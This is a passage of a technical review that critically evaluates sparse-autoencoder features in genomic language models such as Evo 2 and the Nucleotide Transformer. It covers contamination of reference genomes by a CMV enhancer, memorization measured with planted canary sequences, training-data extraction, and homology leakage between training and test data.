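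The SAE is public as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, so other researchers can run these tests, but there is no agreed procedure for them. Ali (2026) argues in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features* that the field lacks a principled way to tell a real concept from an artifact of sequence composition, and proposes combining SAEs with causal interventions. Brixi and colleagues edited the DNA but report no experiment that changed f/19746 itself, so the feature's effect on Evo 2's predictions is unknown.

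### An independent test on 80 genomes

Lindsey and colleagues tested f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, with 386 prophages in published reference datasets. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TN$ counts true negatives, the cases where both the feature and the annotation indicate no prophage. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The metric suits prophages, which make up a small part of most genomes, because a detector can't score well by predicting "no prophage" everywhere.

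The feature's average MCC was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier the team trained on Evo 2's activations and 0.794 for geNomad. A score of 0.636 is good for a single feature from an SAE trained without prophage labels, but it depends on a clean-up step that smooths the signal and discards short regions.

Individual genomes varied widely around this average. In some, f/19746 fired cleanly on prophages, but in others it had a noisy background or fired at scattered, unrelated places. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have had too little training on some bacteria, or that it spreads information about prophages over many components, of which f/19746 is only one.

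The feature may also respond to other mobile DNA. The team manually reviewed 305 regions that at least two of the benchmark's models had flagged outside the known prophages. Of these, 22 were likely phages and 92 were possible phages. The other 191 had weak phage signals, were other kinds of mobile or transferred DNA, or were unlikely to be phages. The review did not examine f/19746 separately, but a feature that tracked mobile DNA in general would produce similar false positives. The 22 likely phages show that the reference annotations are incomplete, so the true scores may be a little higher.

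An untrained control in the same benchmark shows that simple properties of the sequence are enough to distinguish many phage fragments from bacterial ones, though training Evo 2 improves the result. The team trained linear classifiers to label fragments of 8,000 letters as phage or bacterial. The classifier had an MCC of 0.704 with activations from a randomly initialized Evo 2 and 0.974 with activations from the trained model. In a test with equal numbers of both classes and equal error rates, those scores correspond to about 85% and 99% accuracy.

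Lindsey and colleagues also shuffled the letters of each fragment, which preserves its GC content. Classifiers based on the trained Evo 2 then had an MCC of only 0.012 to 0.123, so they can't be relying on GC content alone. They could still be using other aspects of composition that shuffling destroys, such as the frequencies of short strings. A classifier might also put nearly all shuffled DNA in one class, which would give an MCC near zero even if it used GC content on real DNA. The team did not run either control on f/19746.

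### Exon and intron features in the woolly mammoth

Brixi and colleagues make a stronger claim about four features that mark coding sequence, introns, the starts of exons and the ends of exons. They chose them using 50 exon-rich segments of human chromosome 1. For each segment, they ranked features by

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3)$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activation at letter $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the annotated element and 0 outside it. Activation inside the element counts once in the feature's favour, and activation outside counts three times against it. After inspecting the features that ranked highly most often, the team chose one for each element and scored it on 1,000 human genes.

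Brixi and colleagues then applied the four features to a woolly mammoth genome, which other researchers had assembled from a 52,000-year-old skin sample. The features lined up well with the exons and introns. Because the mammoth was absent from Evo 2's training data, they take this as evidence that the features are robust and generalize.

However, the training data included the African elephant, according to the paper's methods section. Mammoths and African elephants shared an ancestor roughly six million years ago, about as recently as humans and chimpanzees. The team filtered out genomes with an estimated difference below 1%, and the mammoth and elephant genomes may even be similar enough for this filter to have treated one as a duplicate of the other. The test also covers only one gene, PDK3, and the team inferred its exon positions in the mammoth from the elephant. Those positions are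 probably right, but only because the two sequences match so closely.

The result is therefore weak evidence that Evo 2 has learned general rules for recognising exons. The model may instead be recognising a gene nearly identical to one in its training data. The mammoth is a better test of the SAE, which was not trained on elephant DNA. It shows that features learned from 16 other species can still be useful in a new one.

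A harder test would use a species with no close relatives in the training data, or would edit the signals that mark exon boundaries. Most introns end with AG, for example, so changing those two letters should weaken a feature that detects the start of the next exon. If the feature instead recognised the gene as a whole, the edit might have little effect.

Brixi and colleagues used edits of this kind to find another feature, f/24278. They introduced mutations into human coding sequences and looked for features that fired after *frameshifts* and premature stop signals. A frameshift is an insertion or deletion that shifts the reading frame, so the cell misreads all the letters that follow. They excluded features that ranked among the top 20 for mutations that replaced one amino acid or left the protein unchanged. They chose f/24278 from the three that remained and measured its precision and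 recall on a separate set of 500 sequences. This is better evidence than the mammoth test because each comparison uses the same gene with and without a known change, so recognising a familiar gene would not be enough to pass. The feature may still detect something simpler than damage to a protein, such as a break in the usual three-letter pattern of coding DNA.

### A benchmark of 55 genomic concepts

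The examples above come from searches for particular concepts. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) compares Evo 2's features with a wider range of human genome annotations. SAE features matched the annotations better than Evo 2's raw activations did for 42 of 55 concepts, and 26 of those 42 had F1 scores above 0.7. Features from intermediate layers did particularly well, which suggests that layer 26 may not be the best choice for every concept. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA also improved the results for human DNA.

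The abstract reports no control for repeats or sequence composition. The SAE features outperform the raw activations, but this doesn't rule out either explanation, because an SAE can also isolate an artifact, or a correlate such as high GC content, better than individual neurons can. Comparing each annotated region with other DNA of the same GC and repeat content would show how much of the F1 score remains after controlling for both.

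An untrained version of Evo 2 would also be a useful baseline. Simon and Zou found hundreds of features for single amino acids in protein models with random weights. An untrained DNA model might similarly have features for particular letters or short strings, and some of these could overlap with genome annotations.

F1 scores also depend on how common the concept is in the test data. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of coding letters and 20% of other letters. If half the test letters are coding, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. If only 1.5% are coding, as in the whole human genome, precision falls to about 0.06 and F1 to about 0.11. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which DNA the test includes.

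Controlling for repeats also takes care, because a filter for low-complexity sequence can miss them. In their search for features that match transcription-factor binding sites, Brixi and colleagues discarded the quarter of sequence windows with the lowest complexity, measured by the entropy of the four letter frequencies. This filter removes windows such as AAAAAA, which has an entropy of 0, but would keep ACGTACGTACGT, a perfect repeat that has the maximum entropy of 2 bits because all four letters are equally common. Most windows from an Alu element would probably pass as well, since a scattered repeat can look like ordinary DNA unless compared with its other copies.

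## A viral feature that exposed contaminated reference genomes

Annotations can also reveal a feature for something that should be missing from a model's training data. In *Decode-gLM* (2025), a University of Oxford team trained SAEs on the Nucleotide Transformer, the DNA model behind SegmentNT. They found that the model represented an enhancer from human cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common herpesvirus, even though its training data excluded viral genomes. The team traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases.

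### An enhancer from an excluded virus

*Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) lists two multispecies versions of the Nucleotide Transformer, with 500 million and 2.5 billion parameters. Both were trained on 850 genomes totaling 174 billion nucleotides, none from plants or viruses.

Across layers and model sizes, the Oxford team's SAEs identified more than 100 functional annotations, although the SAEs had no labels to learn from. The CMV enhancer was one of several regulatory elements from viruses. There are a few ways a model could come to represent it:

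- Whole CMV genomes slipped past the filter.
- Pieces of CMV were present in the genomes of other organisms.
- The model never saw the enhancer, but it learned a feature for similar DNA that also fires on this sequence. Human enhancers contain many of the same binding sites, for example.

The contamination the team found supports the second explanation. Testing the model on the rest of the CMV genome would help to confirm it, since the enhancer makes up only about 400 of the genome's roughly 235,000 letters. If the model learned from whole CMV genomes, it should predict the rest of the virus unusually well too, but if it learned only from the fragments that laboratories use, its advantage should end near the edges of those fragments.

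The contamination need not have been a large part of the training data. Even 1,000 copies of the enhancer would make up only about two letters in every million, but they would be nearly identical and so as easy to learn as a repeat.

### Why laboratories are full of this enhancer

The enhancer's popularity goes back to its discovery in *A very strong enhancer is located upstream of an immediate early gene* (1985). The researchers put enhancerless DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into cells with random fragments of CMV DNA. They recovered two viruses in which overlapping pieces of CMV DNA had replaced the missing enhancer. The CMV enhancer was several times more active than the SV40 one and seemed to work in many cell types and species. It was the strongest enhancer the team had analysed, and they recommended it for *expression vectors*, the DNA constructs that make cells produce a chosen protein.

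The CMV enhancer is now a standard part of DNA constructs. SnapGene's *CMV promoter*, a reference page from a company that makes software for designing such constructs, gives a 508-letter sequence that combines the enhancer with the neighbouring promoter. A laboratory can therefore have CMV DNA without ever working on the virus.

Some of this DNA ends up in sequencing data. In *Masking recurrent contaminants in reference sequences improves specificity of clinical metagenomic sequencing*, Bergada-Pijuan, Pichler and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital test that sequences the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with known viruses. They prepared each of 86 samples once for DNA and once for RNA, and compared the sequences with a database of 224,490 viral genomes. They looked for short regions of those genomes that matched sequences from at least 20% of the samples, or that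 accounted for at least 20% of all the matches to one virus. In a real infection, matches tend to spread across the whole viral genome, so a cluster in one short region is suspicious.

The search found 182 suspicious regions, which the team traced to six origins. Nearly half matched Illumina adapters, short artificial sequences that laboratories attach to DNA before sequencing it. The others came from a control for a coronavirus test, bacterial genomes, bacterial ribosomal RNA, phages and the CMV enhancer.

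The CMV region was 64 letters long and appeared only in the samples prepared for RNA. Bergada-Pijuan and colleagues attribute it to expression vectors used to manufacture enzymes. RNA preparation requires extra enzymes, such as ones that destroy leftover DNA or copy RNA into DNA, and these probably carried traces of the vectors.

This supports the Oxford team's explanation only indirectly. The 64 letters are a natural part of CMV, so the CMV reference genomes are correct and the contamination was in the samples, whereas in the Nucleotide Transformer's case it was in the reference data. The hospital study shows that fragments of the enhancer are found in ordinary laboratory supplies and could enter any sequencing project from there, but it doesn't show which of the 850 training genomes contained them.

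### How foreign DNA enters a reference genome

Steinegger and Salzberg (2020), in *Terminating contamination*, describe how contamination usually enters public genome databases. Extracting DNA from an organism also picks up DNA from other species and from laboratory materials. When software assembles the sequenced fragments, most foreign DNA forms small, separate pieces, but the software sometimes joins it to the organism's DNA. The laboratory then submits the assembly to GenBank, a public database, and the better assemblies go on to RefSeq, a more selective collection.

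GenBank's operator screens submissions for vectors and other artificial sequences and for common contaminants, but some contamination still gets through. Steinegger and Salzberg searched for stretches of at least 100 letters that were at least 90% identical between organisms from different kingdoms, such as an animal and a bacterium. They found 2,161,746 contaminated entries in GenBank (0.54% of the total) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34%).

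This search could not have found the CMV enhancer, because it left out viruses. Some viruses insert their DNA into their hosts' genomes, so viral DNA in an animal genome may belong there. Much of the human genome's own repetitive DNA comes from ancient retroviruses. A feature that matches a virus therefore doesn't prove contamination, but it is a reason to investigate where the matching sequence in the training data came from.

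In one case, Steinegger and Salzberg found convincing evidence of contamination in the reference genome of the worm *C. elegans*. Its X chromosome contained a stretch of 4,231 letters that matched the bacterium *E. coli* perfectly. In raw data from a later sequencing of the same worm strain, they found only six short fragments that matched this stretch, whereas the rest of the chromosome was covered about 100 times over. A newer assembly of the chromosome didn't contain the stretch.

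Kryukov and Imanishi (2016), in *Human Contamination in Public Genome Assemblies*, distinguished contamination from conserved DNA by checking which lineages carry a sequence. If a human-like sequence appears in one fish but in none of its close relatives, the fish is unlikely to have inherited it from a common ancestor with humans. They found human DNA with high confidence in 154 of 45,735 assemblies, about 0.3%.

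Estimates of contamination depend heavily on the data and the standard of proof. An earlier survey of raw sequence data, reported in The Scientist, found AluY, a young type of Alu repeat, in 454 of 2,057 datasets from non-primate species, or about 22%. The survey began after a graduate student searching genome databases for conserved sequences found the same one in very different species. Laboratory work did not confirm the finding, which suggested that the databases were contaminated.

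A model trained on such data could make the same mistake, and some databases contain errors that would support it. *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins* found human DNA, mostly from abundant repeats, in 2,250 genomes of bacteria and archaea. Annotation software had labeled some of it as genes, which created 3,437 entries for proteins that don't exist. Steinegger and Salzberg found a group of 185 supposedly bacterial proteins, 166 of them identical, whose DNA matched the sheep genome. An SAE feature for this group would be monosemantic and have high precision and recall against the database. It would seem to represent a protein so important that distantly related bacteria had preserved it unchanged.

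### Checking that the model learned its features

The Oxford team also probed a randomly initialised Nucleotide Transformer, and concluded from this control that the model had learned their features during pretraining. The control matters because SAEs can find clean features in random networks. The model's six-letter tokens help explain why an enhancer is a harder target than a word. Inserting one extra letter before the enhancer changes nearly all its tokens, so a feature for any one token would be of little use. A feature that covers the enhancer reliably has to recognise it in six different ways of splitting it into tokens.

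The control supports the idea that the model learned about the enhancer during training, and the contaminated records are a plausible source. Neither finding shows that those records were necessary. Testing that would require removing them, retraining the model and checking whether the feature disappears. It would take less compute to train two copies of a small model, one with the enhancer added to its training data and one with it kept out.

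A feature that has learned one 400-letter sequence is useful for finding that sequence, but it may have nothing to do with how enhancers work. *Hidden State Genomics* gives some reason for caution. It trained SAEs on all 24 layers of a second, 500-million-parameter version of the Nucleotide Transformer and compared the features with maps of regulatory DNA. The matches were inconsistent across layers and did not justify a causal interpretation. Changing some features did alter a classifier's predictions in experiments on DNA that binds the cancer drug cisplatin. The study concludes that the model represents local sequence patterns better than complex regulation spread across the genome.

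These results are compatible with the more than 100 annotations in *Decode-gLM*. A named element such as the CMV enhancer has nearly the same sequence wherever it occurs, while human regulatory regions with very different sequences can do similar jobs. One could test the CMV feature by rearranging the enhancer's binding sites. The 1985 study found that different parts of the enhancer could each replace SV40's missing enhancer, so some rearranged versions should still work. If the feature fired only on the standard arrangement, it would be detecting a specific sequence used in laboratories rather than enhancer function.

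### A broader feature for HIV

The team next looked for relationships among features with a *Meta-SAE*, a second SAE trained on the decoder weights of the first. An ordinary SAE breaks down an activation vector. A Meta-SAE breaks down the direction $d_i$ that belongs to each feature:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j m_{ij}\,u_j$$

Here $b$ is a learned offset, the $u_j$ are the directions of the new, more general features, and most of the weights $m_{ij}$ are zero. If several features have a large weight on the same $u_j$, their directions share a component. The Meta-SAE found one such more general feature, related to several annotations from HIV.

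HIV is also a virus, so the same question about the training data applies to this feature. Laboratories use vectors built from parts of HIV to insert genes into cells, which makes contamination possible. Retroviruses that entered animal genomes long ago are another possible source, because they share some of HIV's structure. A third possible source is mislabelled reference sequence. Bergada-Pijuan and colleagues found that Illumina adapters caused false detections of HIV-1 because some viral reference sequences contained adapter sequence.

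The shared direction shows that the SAE represents several HIV elements in related ways, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a concept of HIV as a virus. Elements that sit side by side in the same genetic vectors would tend to be active together, and SAEs can mix features that often occur together. Checking whether the abstract feature also fires on HIV genes that these vectors leave out would help distinguish these explanations.

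### Steering toward antibiotic resistance

In a final experiment, the team used a feature for antibiotic resistance to steer the model's predictions for the gene for 16S ribosomal RNA, part of the bacterial ribosome, which makes proteins. Steering moved the model toward A1408G, a mutation that replaces A with G at position 1408. Aminoglycoside antibiotics attach to the ribosome around this position, and the mutation makes bacteria resistant to them.

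This is more specific than an overall change in the model's predictions, and it shows the feature can influence them in a biologically meaningful way. But a feature that only encodes the sequences of resistant strains could have the same effect, since those sequences have a G at that position. It would be useful to steer with unrelated features of equal strength, and to measure how often the resistance feature also favours G at positions where G makes no difference. Predicting a resistance mutation absent from the training data would be stronger evidence that the model had learned something about how resistance arises.

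### Which contaminants a feature search would miss

The CMV feature is accurate for finding the CMV enhancer. It becomes an artifact when someone treats it as evidence about the organisms in the training data, such as by concluding that an animal carries a CMV-like enhancer because the feature fires on its genome. It would also spoil an experiment that used the enhancer to test how the model handles unfamiliar viral DNA. The feature was still valuable to an auditor because it led to a fault in the data.

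The discovery depended on having a label for the enhancer and knowing that viruses were supposed to be absent. Many contaminants don't meet both conditions. The Nucleotide Transformer's training data include bacteria as well as animals, so the same search would probably have had mixed success with other contaminants:

| Contaminant | Usually has a label | Should be absent from all training data | Likely to stand out |
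|---|---|---|---|
| CMV enhancer in an animal genome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antibiotic-resistance gene from a vector | Yes | No, bacteria carry such genes naturally | No |
| *E. coli* DNA in a worm genome | Yes | No | No |
| Human repeat in a bacterial genome | Yes | No | No |
| Illumina adapter | Often not | Yes | Only if someone adds a label |

Expression vectors usually carry a resistance gene so that researchers can kill the cells that failed to take up the vector. A vector that brought the CMV enhancer into a genome could also have brought a resistance gene, but only the enhancer would look out of place.

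The choice of labels therefore matters as much as the SAE. The human annotations in *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, may include no entry for a viral or laboratory element. A feature for the CMV enhancer could then remain unlabelled, or receive the more general label "enhancer" and be counted as a success. Adding common vector parts, adapters and excluded viruses to the list of labels would be an easy improvement. The same labels could be used on Evo 2. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but a filter that removes genomes labelled as viral doesn't remove viral fragments from genomes labelled as something else.

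Rare contaminants are harder to find even with the right labels, because SAEs recover common features much more reliably than rare ones. The training data may still contain a few copies of an excluded virus even if no feature matches it. When the sequence is known, searching the data directly is more reliable than searching for a feature. The SAE is most useful when nobody has thought to look for the sequence, or when the training data are not public.

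An auditor could still find unlabeled contaminants by collecting the sequences on which each feature fires most strongly and checking whether they are nearly identical in organisms from different kingdoms. This would combine an SAE with Steinegger and Salzberg's rule, and it could catch the human repeats and the *E. coli* DNA in the table. It would also flag some genuine sequences, such as parts of ribosomal RNA, which have changed very little over billions of years.

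Bergada-Pijuan and colleagues faced a similar problem because Torque Teno virus is so common in human blood that their method would have treated its DNA as contamination at a threshold of 10%. They chose 20% to keep it. At that setting, replacing the suspicious regions with N and also masking human DNA removed between 50% and 89% of the false detections of human viruses in a set of control samples, and every virus actually present remained detectable.

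## Measuring memorization in genomic language models

The CMV feature may be a stored copy of one 400-letter laboratory sequence. How likely that is depends on how much DNA these models store. Researchers test for *memorization* by checking whether a model reproduces a particular training sequence, and whether it gives that sequence an unusually high probability compared with similar sequences outside its training data. Both kinds of evidence are harder to interpret in DNA than in text.

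### Why a match proves less in DNA

If a language model writes 500 characters that match a news article, it almost certainly trained on the article or a copy of it. A long match in DNA is weaker evidence of memorization, because real DNA isn't random. Two random sequences of 64 letters agree with a probability of $4^{-64}$, or about 3 in $10^{39}$, but two strains of a bacterium can share thousands of letters through *homology*, meaning that they inherited them from a common ancestor. A model that has learned what a gene looks like across hundreds of strains can therefore write a stretch that matches one strain's record almost perfectly, even if it never stored that record. Tandem repeats are even easier to match, because the model only has to copy its own output.

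Text has a milder version of this problem. Many checks for whether a passage was in the training data look for shared runs of words, so they miss paraphrases and translations. The talk *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* discusses the problems with defining training data by this kind of overlap. Near copies are the norm in DNA, where nearly every sequence has relatives.

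### Planting random sequences

One solution is to plant sequences that have no relatives. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) added 100 random 64-letter sequences, called *canaries*, to the data for fine-tuning four DNA models. They planted 25 canaries once each, 25 five times, 25 ten times and 25 twenty times. The other data were 1,000 256-letter sequences from *E. coli*, yeast, a collection of promoters or a random generator.

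They measured memorization in three ways. For *extraction*, they gave the model the start of a canary, searched for likely continuations and ranked the true one among them. The *perplexity gap* is the model's perplexity on unseen test sequences divided by its perplexity on canaries, so a value above 1 means the model predicts the canaries better. *Membership inference* uses the model's loss on a sequence to guess whether the sequence was in the training data, and AUROC measures how well this works.

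| Model | Canaries recovered | Perplexity gap | Membership AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM, a small transformer (13 million parameters) | 8–12% with one copy, 88–100% with 20 | 1.00–1.02 | 0.72–0.76 |
| HyenaDNA (14 million) | Rises to 18–40% with 20 copies | 0.53–0.96 | 0.73–0.74 |
| DNABERT-2, a masked model (117 million) | About 12–15%, however many copies | 1.51–1.61 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2 (7 billion) | 100% on real DNA, even with one copy | 1.29–1.53 | 0.70–0.79 |

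Repetition had a strong effect on SimpleDNALM and almost none on DNABERT-2. Evo recovered every canary when the surrounding data were real DNA. With random data, its overall recovery was very unstable, at 5%, 96% and 100% in three training runs, so the average is a poor summary.

Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to detect memorization. DNABERT-2 has the largest perplexity gap but low extraction rates, while SimpleDNALM has almost no gap but high extraction rates. An auditor who used only one of these measures would miss memorization in one of the two models. The team therefore rates each model by its worst result on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives Evo 1.00 and the others 0.48 to 0.55.

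That advice is sensible, but some of the results behind it are hard to reconcile. SimpleDNALM's average perplexity on canaries was between 3.83 and 3.93, and guessing among four letters gives 4. A model that could write out half of the canaries letter by letter would have a far lower average. Perhaps the test counts a canary as recovered when the model ranks it above the other candidates, which takes only a slight preference. If so, the extraction rates overstate how much anyone could extract from the model. HyenaDNA's perplexities, from 15 to 62, are worse than guessing, so its fine-tuning or scoring probably went wrong. All four models had nearly the same perplexity on canaries as on ordinary training sequences, so the gap seems to reflect general overfitting to a small dataset more than the repetition of canaries.

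The experiment also exposed the models to canaries far more than normal training would. The 100 canaries account for $25 \times (1 + 5 + 10 + 20) = 900$ records, almost as many as the 1,000 ordinary ones. Fine-tuning could run for up to 25 passes through the data for Evo and 50 for the others, so a model might see even a single-copy canary dozens of times. The results show that DNA models can memorize sequences under these conditions, but not how much a model like Evo 2 memorizes from trillions of letters. Nemecek and colleagues leave open whether models memorize real sequences at the same rate as random ones.

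### Long training sequences in Evo 2's output

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, looked for memorized natural DNA in the released 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They prompted it with short pieces of DNA from phages and *plasmids* (small, usually circular pieces of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosomes). When a prompt repeatedly produced nearly the same output, they compared that output with other phage and plasmid records from the training data. They found 888 clusters of matching outputs in 304 runs. The table shows how many clusters remained after each filter.

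| Filter | Events left | Distinct regions | What the remaining events show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches at least 500 letters of a training record, with at least 99% identity | 85 | 70 | Evo 2 writes long stretches of DNA found in its training data |
| Matches only one record and is not repetitive | 22 | 14 | Simple repeats and widely shared sequences don't explain the match |
| No relative with 99% identity among the records used for prompts | 11 | not reported | Nearly identical records don't explain it either |
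| No relative with 98% identity among those records | 4 | 2 | Slightly more distant relatives don't explain it |

The first filter leaves 9.6% of the clusters, but the team had already selected prompts whose outputs agreed, so this figure doesn't measure how much of Evo 2's output is memorized. The runs used about 91,000 prompts and produced 85 matches, or roughly one per 1,000 prompts. Of these matches, 45 were at least 1,000 letters long, and the longest covered the full output of 5,000 letters.

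Requiring a match to a single record removes about three-quarters of these events. However, the search covered only part of Evo 2's training data, which also includes whole bacterial genomes. Many of these genomes contain prophages, so a phage sequence that is unique among the searched records may have copies elsewhere in the training data.

The last two filters account for related sequences. Mao and colleagues took their prompts from one half of the phage and plasmid records and searched for matches in the other half. If the first half contained a close relative of the matched stretch, Evo 2 could have learned the sequence from that relative. Four events pass the strictest filter. Three of them overlap in one phage genome and cover about 3,500 letters each, and the fourth is a 517-letter piece of a plasmid.

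The strictest result doesn't depend on the exact threshold. When the team included smaller clusters, the same 15 of 84 survived at both 98% and 95%, and 13 of those came from phages. Even at 99%, only 5 of 57 plasmid clusters survived, compared with 21 of 27 phage clusters. This is unsurprising because bacteria pass plasmids to one another, so near-identical copies appear in many records.

But an event that fails the homology filter could still be memorization. Both halves of the data were in Evo 2's training set, so the model may have memorized a stretch because it appeared in several records. The 85 events are good evidence that Evo 2 can reproduce long stretches of DNA from its training data. The final four concern the narrower question of whether the sequence came from one particular record.

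A comparison with DNA outside the training data would help more than another filter. Mao and colleagues compared the outputs only with training records, so their results don't show how often homology alone produces 500-letter matches. Repeating the search against phages sequenced after Evo 2's training would provide that baseline.

High confidence was a poor sign of memorization in Evo 2. Studies of text models have used low perplexity, which indicates high confidence, to find passages that a model may have memorized. But when Mao and colleagues had Evo 2 always choose the most probable next letter, outputs that matched training data had a higher median perplexity (1.079) than the rest (1.008). They then took the output with the lowest perplexity from each of 27 runs. None matched the training data, and 26 failed at least one check for repeats or low complexity, so ranking outputs by confidence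 would mostly find sequences in which Evo 2 repeats itself.

The team also tested messenger RNA, the copies of genes that cells use to make proteins. Four of 115 clusters matched training data, and one 531-letter match passed the uniqueness filter.

These results make it more plausible that Evo 2's prophage feature activates on some prophages because the model has memorized them. The test with scrambled CRISPR spacers had not ruled this out.

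### The effects of repeated training data

Nemecek and colleagues describe two studies of *deduplication*, the removal of repeated passages from training data, in text models. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that it reduced the amount of memorized text in a model's output about tenfold, and Kandpal and colleagues found that it made extraction attacks less successful. Neither result necessarily carries over to DNA. Evo 2's deduplication, for example, left scattered repeats in place, and Nemecek and colleagues report that nobody had evaluated deduplication on genomic training data.

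Duplicates can also make a model worse in general. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens. In most cases, the majority of the data was unique and the rest consisted of many copies of a small sample. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of all training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

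The damage peaked at intermediate amounts of repetition. A model can't memorize a large sample that it sees only a few times, and it can memorize a tiny sample cheaply. In between, memorizing is possible but takes up much of the model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues explain why training would still favour it with rough numbers. The 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size has about 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% perfectly but becomes as poor as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss is

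$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly below 2.0, so the training objective rewards the trade even though the model has become much worse on new text.

Repeated training data harmed copying the most. The team tested copying by measuring each model's loss on 11 copies of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied as badly as models a third of their size, while their loss on ordinary text rose only as much as if they had been about 15% smaller. A score for the induction heads behind this copying also fell more than general performance. When the name "Potters" came up again, a small model trained on unique text assigned its ending a probability above 97%, but the same model trained on repeated data assigned it a probability below 4%.

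*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that when models trained on a whole dataset several times, the penalty for repetition grew faster than linearly with the number of repeats. The penalty was steeper for larger models and smaller datasets. The models still learned something from repeated tokens, so more passes can be worthwhile when there is no new data.

None of these experiments used DNA, and repeated DNA could have the opposite effect on copying. A model can lower its loss by storing a record that appears in many separate training examples, but when two copies of a repeat lie in the same stretch of input, it can instead copy one from the other, which should strengthen induction heads. Genomes contain both kinds of repetition. Evo 2 passed a test of copying across a million letters, so its training evidently didn't destroy this ability, but the test doesn't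 show whether duplicate records weakened it.

### Whether features store particular sequences

Hernandez and colleagues came close to locating memorization inside a model. In a two-layer transformer, repeated data seemed to have replaced an induction head with a simpler head that links particular tokens. They left measuring how many parameters a model devotes to memorized text to later work. They also didn't use SAEs, so their results don't show what a feature for a memorized passage would look like.

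Protein models contain features that seem closer to stored sequence. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 and found many *family-specific* features, which they defined as features that could predict membership of a protein family with an F1 above 0.7. One fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes that break down antibiotics, but only weakly on similar structures in other proteins.

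The number of family-specific features peaked in ESM-2's early-to-middle layers. It also rose when the SAE had a larger dictionary or allowed fewer active features at once, so the count depends on the SAE's settings as well as on ESM-2. The researchers suggest that family membership may be one of the strongest signals for reconstructing activations.

A feature can be specific to a protein family without storing a memorized sequence. Adams and colleagues grouped their test proteins at 30% identity, so most of the proteins that a feature recognised differed from one another at more than two-thirds of their positions. A stored copy of one protein would be unlikely to match such distant relatives. These features probably encode what a family has in common, which is more general than a single training sequence but less general than a rule about how proteins fold. Steering supports this view because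 it changed a protein least at the positions conserved in its family. But the team averaged only over 168 features that left more than a fifth of the sequence unchanged at low steering strength, and this selection favours the result.

Adams and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and colleagues, who estimated the influence of individual training proteins and found that related proteins in the training data largely determine the probability a protein model assigns to a sequence. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites similar evidence that protein models predict structure mainly by retrieving memorized patterns of amino acids that evolved together.

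Ordinary labels are unlikely to show which features depend on particular training sequences. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports labels written by GPT-5 for all 16,384 features of an SAE for the protein model ESM-C. Of these features, 284 are labeled as repeats and 967 as compositional bias (an unusual mix of amino acids), together about 8% of the total. Another 2,254 are labeled as domains. If one of these domain features activates on a single sequence that appeared many times in training, its label would still be accurate but would not indicate memorization.

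None of these studies measured what share of a DNA model's SAE features store particular sequences. To measure this, a researcher could pretrain a small DNA model on data with planted sequences (canaries) at known repetition rates, train an SAE on the model, and look for features that fire on one canary but not on other random DNA. Ablating such a feature should make that canary, but not the others, harder to extract.

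For natural sequences, the researcher could measure how quickly a feature's activation falls as the input diverges from the training record. A feature that stores one record should weaken after a few percent of the letters change, whereas a family feature should still fire on relatives that share only half their letters with the record. The comparison should include both artificial mutants and natural relatives missing from the training data, since random mutations can also destroy a gene's function.

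### Homology leakage between training and test data

Related sequences also distort tests for memorization. A held-out test sequence may have a close relative in the training data, which is called *homology leakage*. *Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* found that models for predicting human gene activity performed differently depending on how similar the test sequences were to training sequences. A model with no understanding of gene regulation can do well on test sequences that resemble training sequences, because similar DNA tends to have similar activity.

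Including the same genomes in training and test data can greatly inflate a model's measured accuracy. *A leakage-aware genomic prediction pipeline for meropenem resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* (2026) describes a model that predicted antibiotic resistance in bacteria with 91.7% accuracy under these conditions. On an independent collection, the model detected only 22.3% of resistant strains. Other differences between the collections may explain some of that drop, but accuracy on the original test set did not indicate that it would occur.

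Removing exact duplicates isn't enough to rule out memorization. *LEMON-ZEST* (2026), which introduces a protein model, found no identical sequences when it compared its fine-tuning data with its benchmarks. But about 10% of the benchmark proteins shared at least 70% of their sequence with a fine-tuning protein, and about 2.5% shared at least 90%. The paper's conclusion that its results reflect generalization rather than memorization is too strong, because the comparison left out the roughly 90 million proteins used for pretraining.

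There are several ways to divide the data more carefully:

- Holding out whole chromosomes prevents overlapping pieces of the same region from ending up on both sides, which can happen in a random split. *LOCO-EPI* (2025) uses this approach for predicting which enhancers control which genes. Repeats and related genes on other chromosomes still leak.
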